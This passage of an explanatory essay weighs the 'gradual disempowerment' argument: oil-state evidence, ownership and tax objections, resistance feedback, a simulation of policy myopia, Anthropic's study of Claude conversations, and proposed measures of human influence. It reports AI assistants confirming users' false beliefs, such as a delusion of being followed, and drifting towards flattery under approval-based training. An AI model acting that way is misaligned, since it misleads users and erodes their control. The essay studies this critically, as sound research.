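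Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without taxing much human work. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

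This suggests that well-established democratic institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on taxing its citizens' work. But it does not test the whole argument, because even the richest oil state needs human officials and soldiers.

### Could people keep control through ownership?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts that AI might end human wages but doubts that people would lose their economic power. People own the machines and the companies, so the income would go to them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition could drive their pay down to the cost of running them, because copying software is cheap, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income. If AI earned €60 of every €100 in an economy, a 50% tax on that income, passed on to people, would leave people with €70.

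Culture might follow the same pattern. Even if AI made every film and news report, people with money would still decide what to pay for. Davidson also expects people to imitate those who visibly flourish, which would work against media that harm their users.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but if AI did all the work, most people would be in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if she loses her pension. Income can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Culture shapes what people want to buy, so buyers' preferences may be a weak check on whoever produces most of the culture.

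The example of the king also counts against the argument, because English monarchs lost their power through open conflict rather than a slow drift that nobody noticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. If people fight as hard to keep their influence as monarchs did, its loss may not be gradual at all.

Davidson's main objection is that the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies probably wouldn't let competition strip them of control if they had aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what the people it works for want. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and a group that small should be able to coordinate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. So he thinks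 most people are more likely to lose their influence to a small elite.

The outcome depends largely on whose wishes a government's AI would follow. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. If it served the state as an institution, the president might merely sign what the AI recommended. Defenders of the argument consider the second outcome realistic because people who run large organisations already often serve the organisation's interests more than they direct it. Davidson asks why leaders would not notice this and change the AI's goals.

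Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain. A company's owner could let an AI system run everything in return for a century of wealth, and rivals might have to do the same or lose their business. Davidson tried to construct the strongest scenario of this kind, with about 20 leading AI companies in several competing blocs. Customers choose AI that flatters them and gives them an edge over other people, then adopt beliefs that justify the choice. Those who object use AI less, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected.

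Handing over decisions may also not be bad in itself. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI might increase their effective control over events, much as a good lawyer helps a client get what she wants. A related argument is that industrialisation was largely good for humanity, even though European aristocrats lost most of their relative power. But they lost it to other people, who had much the same basic needs and gave the aristocrats the same legal rights as everyone else.

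### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance. He argues that their scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process.

Suppose each point of influence that people lose in one part of society causes g further points of loss elsewhere. The total loss from one initial point is then 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, people lose two points in all. If g is 1 or more, the losses continue until no influence is left. But if g is 1.1 and people win back 0.3 points through resistance for every point lost, the net figure is 0.8, and the loss stops at five points.

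Losses that reinforce one another therefore end in total disempowerment only if each round of losses, after any resistance, is at least as large as the one before. Nobody has measured how the rounds compare in size, and this probably varies between countries and over time.

Jedlička names several sources of resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and won rules on the use of AI. He expects job losses to create political movements against AI, while people whose income depends on AI defend it. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

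He calls one extreme possibility a "social singularity", in which people who expect superhuman AI cause a sudden break in society before that AI exists. For instance, a mass movement might force governments to stop its development, so a prediction of disempowerment could help prevent it.

But resistance does not always work. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers delayed the new technology only briefly. Strikes also depend on employers needing the strikers. The screenwriters had leverage because studios could not make their shows without them, and a similar strike would achieve much less once AI could write the scripts. Resistance may therefore be strongest early, when the harm is still hard to see. Jedlička also accepts that disempowerment could last a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

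Davidson considers a gradual loss of control less urgent to work on now than a sudden takeover, which might leave no time to react. He argues that a gradual loss would give people years to study the problem, with powerful AI to help them.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that people could wait. Sahoo argues that AI systems that select information for its ability to hold attention will keep governments busy with visible crises. Specialists in long-term problems will leave or move to emergency work, and eventually nobody in the state will be able to challenge the AI's recommendations. In his simulation, human capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions.

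These figures depend on the model's rates of decline and on Sahoo's starting assumption that capacity cannot recover once it falls below a certain level, so they are not forecasts. Real institutions have sometimes rebuilt abilities they had lost, at considerable cost. His proposals are still useful if the danger is uncertain. They include protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate on certain major decisions themselves, even if this is slower.

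### How much control is there to lose?

Some critics doubt that ordinary people have much control to lose. If most citizens of a democracy wanted a company to switch off a data centre, they could not simply force it to, because the company has legal rights and legislation takes time. Wealthy people and large firms had disproportionate influence long before modern AI, so a decline in most people's influence might have little to do with AI.

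Defenders reply that a large majority that cares strongly about something can usually get a law passed eventually, and they fear people could lose this slow and imperfect power. But the disagreement over Gilens and Page's study shows that even voters' present influence is hard to measure. Without a reliable baseline, researchers will struggle to show that AI has reduced that influence.

### Evidence from conversations with an AI assistant

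*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of disempowerment so far, looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. In one of their examples, a resident who wants to protect a forest asks an AI assistant to write her comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her view and she submits it anyway, she has lost some influence even though she took part.

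A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for such harm. It had these steps:

1. A small language model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rated each remaining conversation as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.
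3. For moderate and severe cases, the larger model looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had written.
4. Software grouped similar cases and summarised them, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private conversations.

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. In a typical case, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that conspirators were following him. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The larger model detected signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations, and that actions had been in 0.018%.

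About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

These figures could be too high or too low. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, so the number of moderate cases could be well off. The first step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The study could detect actual harm only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, so Sharma and colleagues consider the rates of actual harm lower bounds.

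Two other results are more relevant to gradual change. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect changes in who left ratings. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train their models to win approval, many assistants could develop the same tendency to confirm what users already believe, without anyone intending it.

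This evidence falls far short of showing that people are losing control of institutions. The study covers one company's product in one week, and a user who lets Claude write her love letters may have as much political influence as before. Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that such use could lead to a loss of control, though they did not test it. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if the AI distorts what the people in those teams want, more of the economy and culture will reflect values that nobody holds. A direct test might compare councils that rely on AI advice with similar councils that don't, to see whether the first group's decisions respond less to what residents want.

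The evidence that AI is replacing human work is clearer, at least at the companies that build it. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But Anthropic's managers can still decide what the code should do, so this is much better evidence that AI can take over human tasks than that people lose influence as a result.

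### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how far the economy, culture and government depend on AI instead of people. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of public bodies that would each monitor one sector and warn the others when harms approach a critical threshold. She leaves open how to set the thresholds. The table lists some measures that would fit these proposals.

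| Measure | Possible warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wages as a share of national income | A steady fall | Many other causes, such as trade and the market power of large firms |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from human work | A steady fall | A government may tax AI heavily in order to share its profits |
| Share of software's recommendations that officials change | A fall towards zero | The software may simply have improved |
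| Share of news and entertainment that AI produces | A steady rise | Hard to detect, and people may have chosen the content |
| Time an office would need to resume work without its software | A rise from days to years | Expensive to test, and covers one office at a time |

These measures can be ambiguous. For example, workers' share of business income in the United States fell by several percentage points in the 2000s, long before companies could use language models.

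Better tests could remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose officials at a benefits office once changed 10% of the software's recommendations and now change 2%. The software may be making fewer mistakes, or the officials may be checking less carefully. The office could find out by occasionally inserting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the officials catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

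A larger problem is that most of these measures track how much institutions need people, but don't test the theory's assumption that people's influence depends on that need. If Davidson is right, wages could fall to almost nothing while people kept their influence through ownership and taxes. Researchers would also have to track who owns AI companies and whether governments still do what voters ask.

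No single index is likely to show whether people will permanently lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI can do and society's capacity to control it, but they note that neither has an agreed unit of measurement, so nobody can calculate the gap. The measure closest to their definition of permanent disempowerment is the time an office needs to resume work without its software, because it indicates whether people could take a task back.

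### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published on the news site Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will give such systems decision-making power, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

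Executives at Anthropic's rivals spoke up for human control without naming the company. The Straits Times reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society and that OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

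He also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei. All these executives run competing businesses and have a commercial interest in appearing trustworthy, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

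Most importantly, Amodei's reply distinguished between governing and doing tasks. He opposes handing government over to AI, but he thinks giving AI more freedom in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software is often clearly desirable, because it could save many lives. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) adds that he would consider slowing or stopping some uses of AI, to limit job losses and to restrict its ability to develop more powerful AI on its own.

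A self-driving car can take its passenger to work without deciding where she should live. Inside a government, the distinction between doing a task and taking control is much less clear. A minister could reasonably give AI the tasks of checking a housing claim, summarising objections to a hospital closure and drafting a clause of a bill. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government could lose control by handing over enough such tasks, without ever deciding to let AI govern. To guard against that, it would have to keep checking whether its own staff could still do the work and overrule the software.
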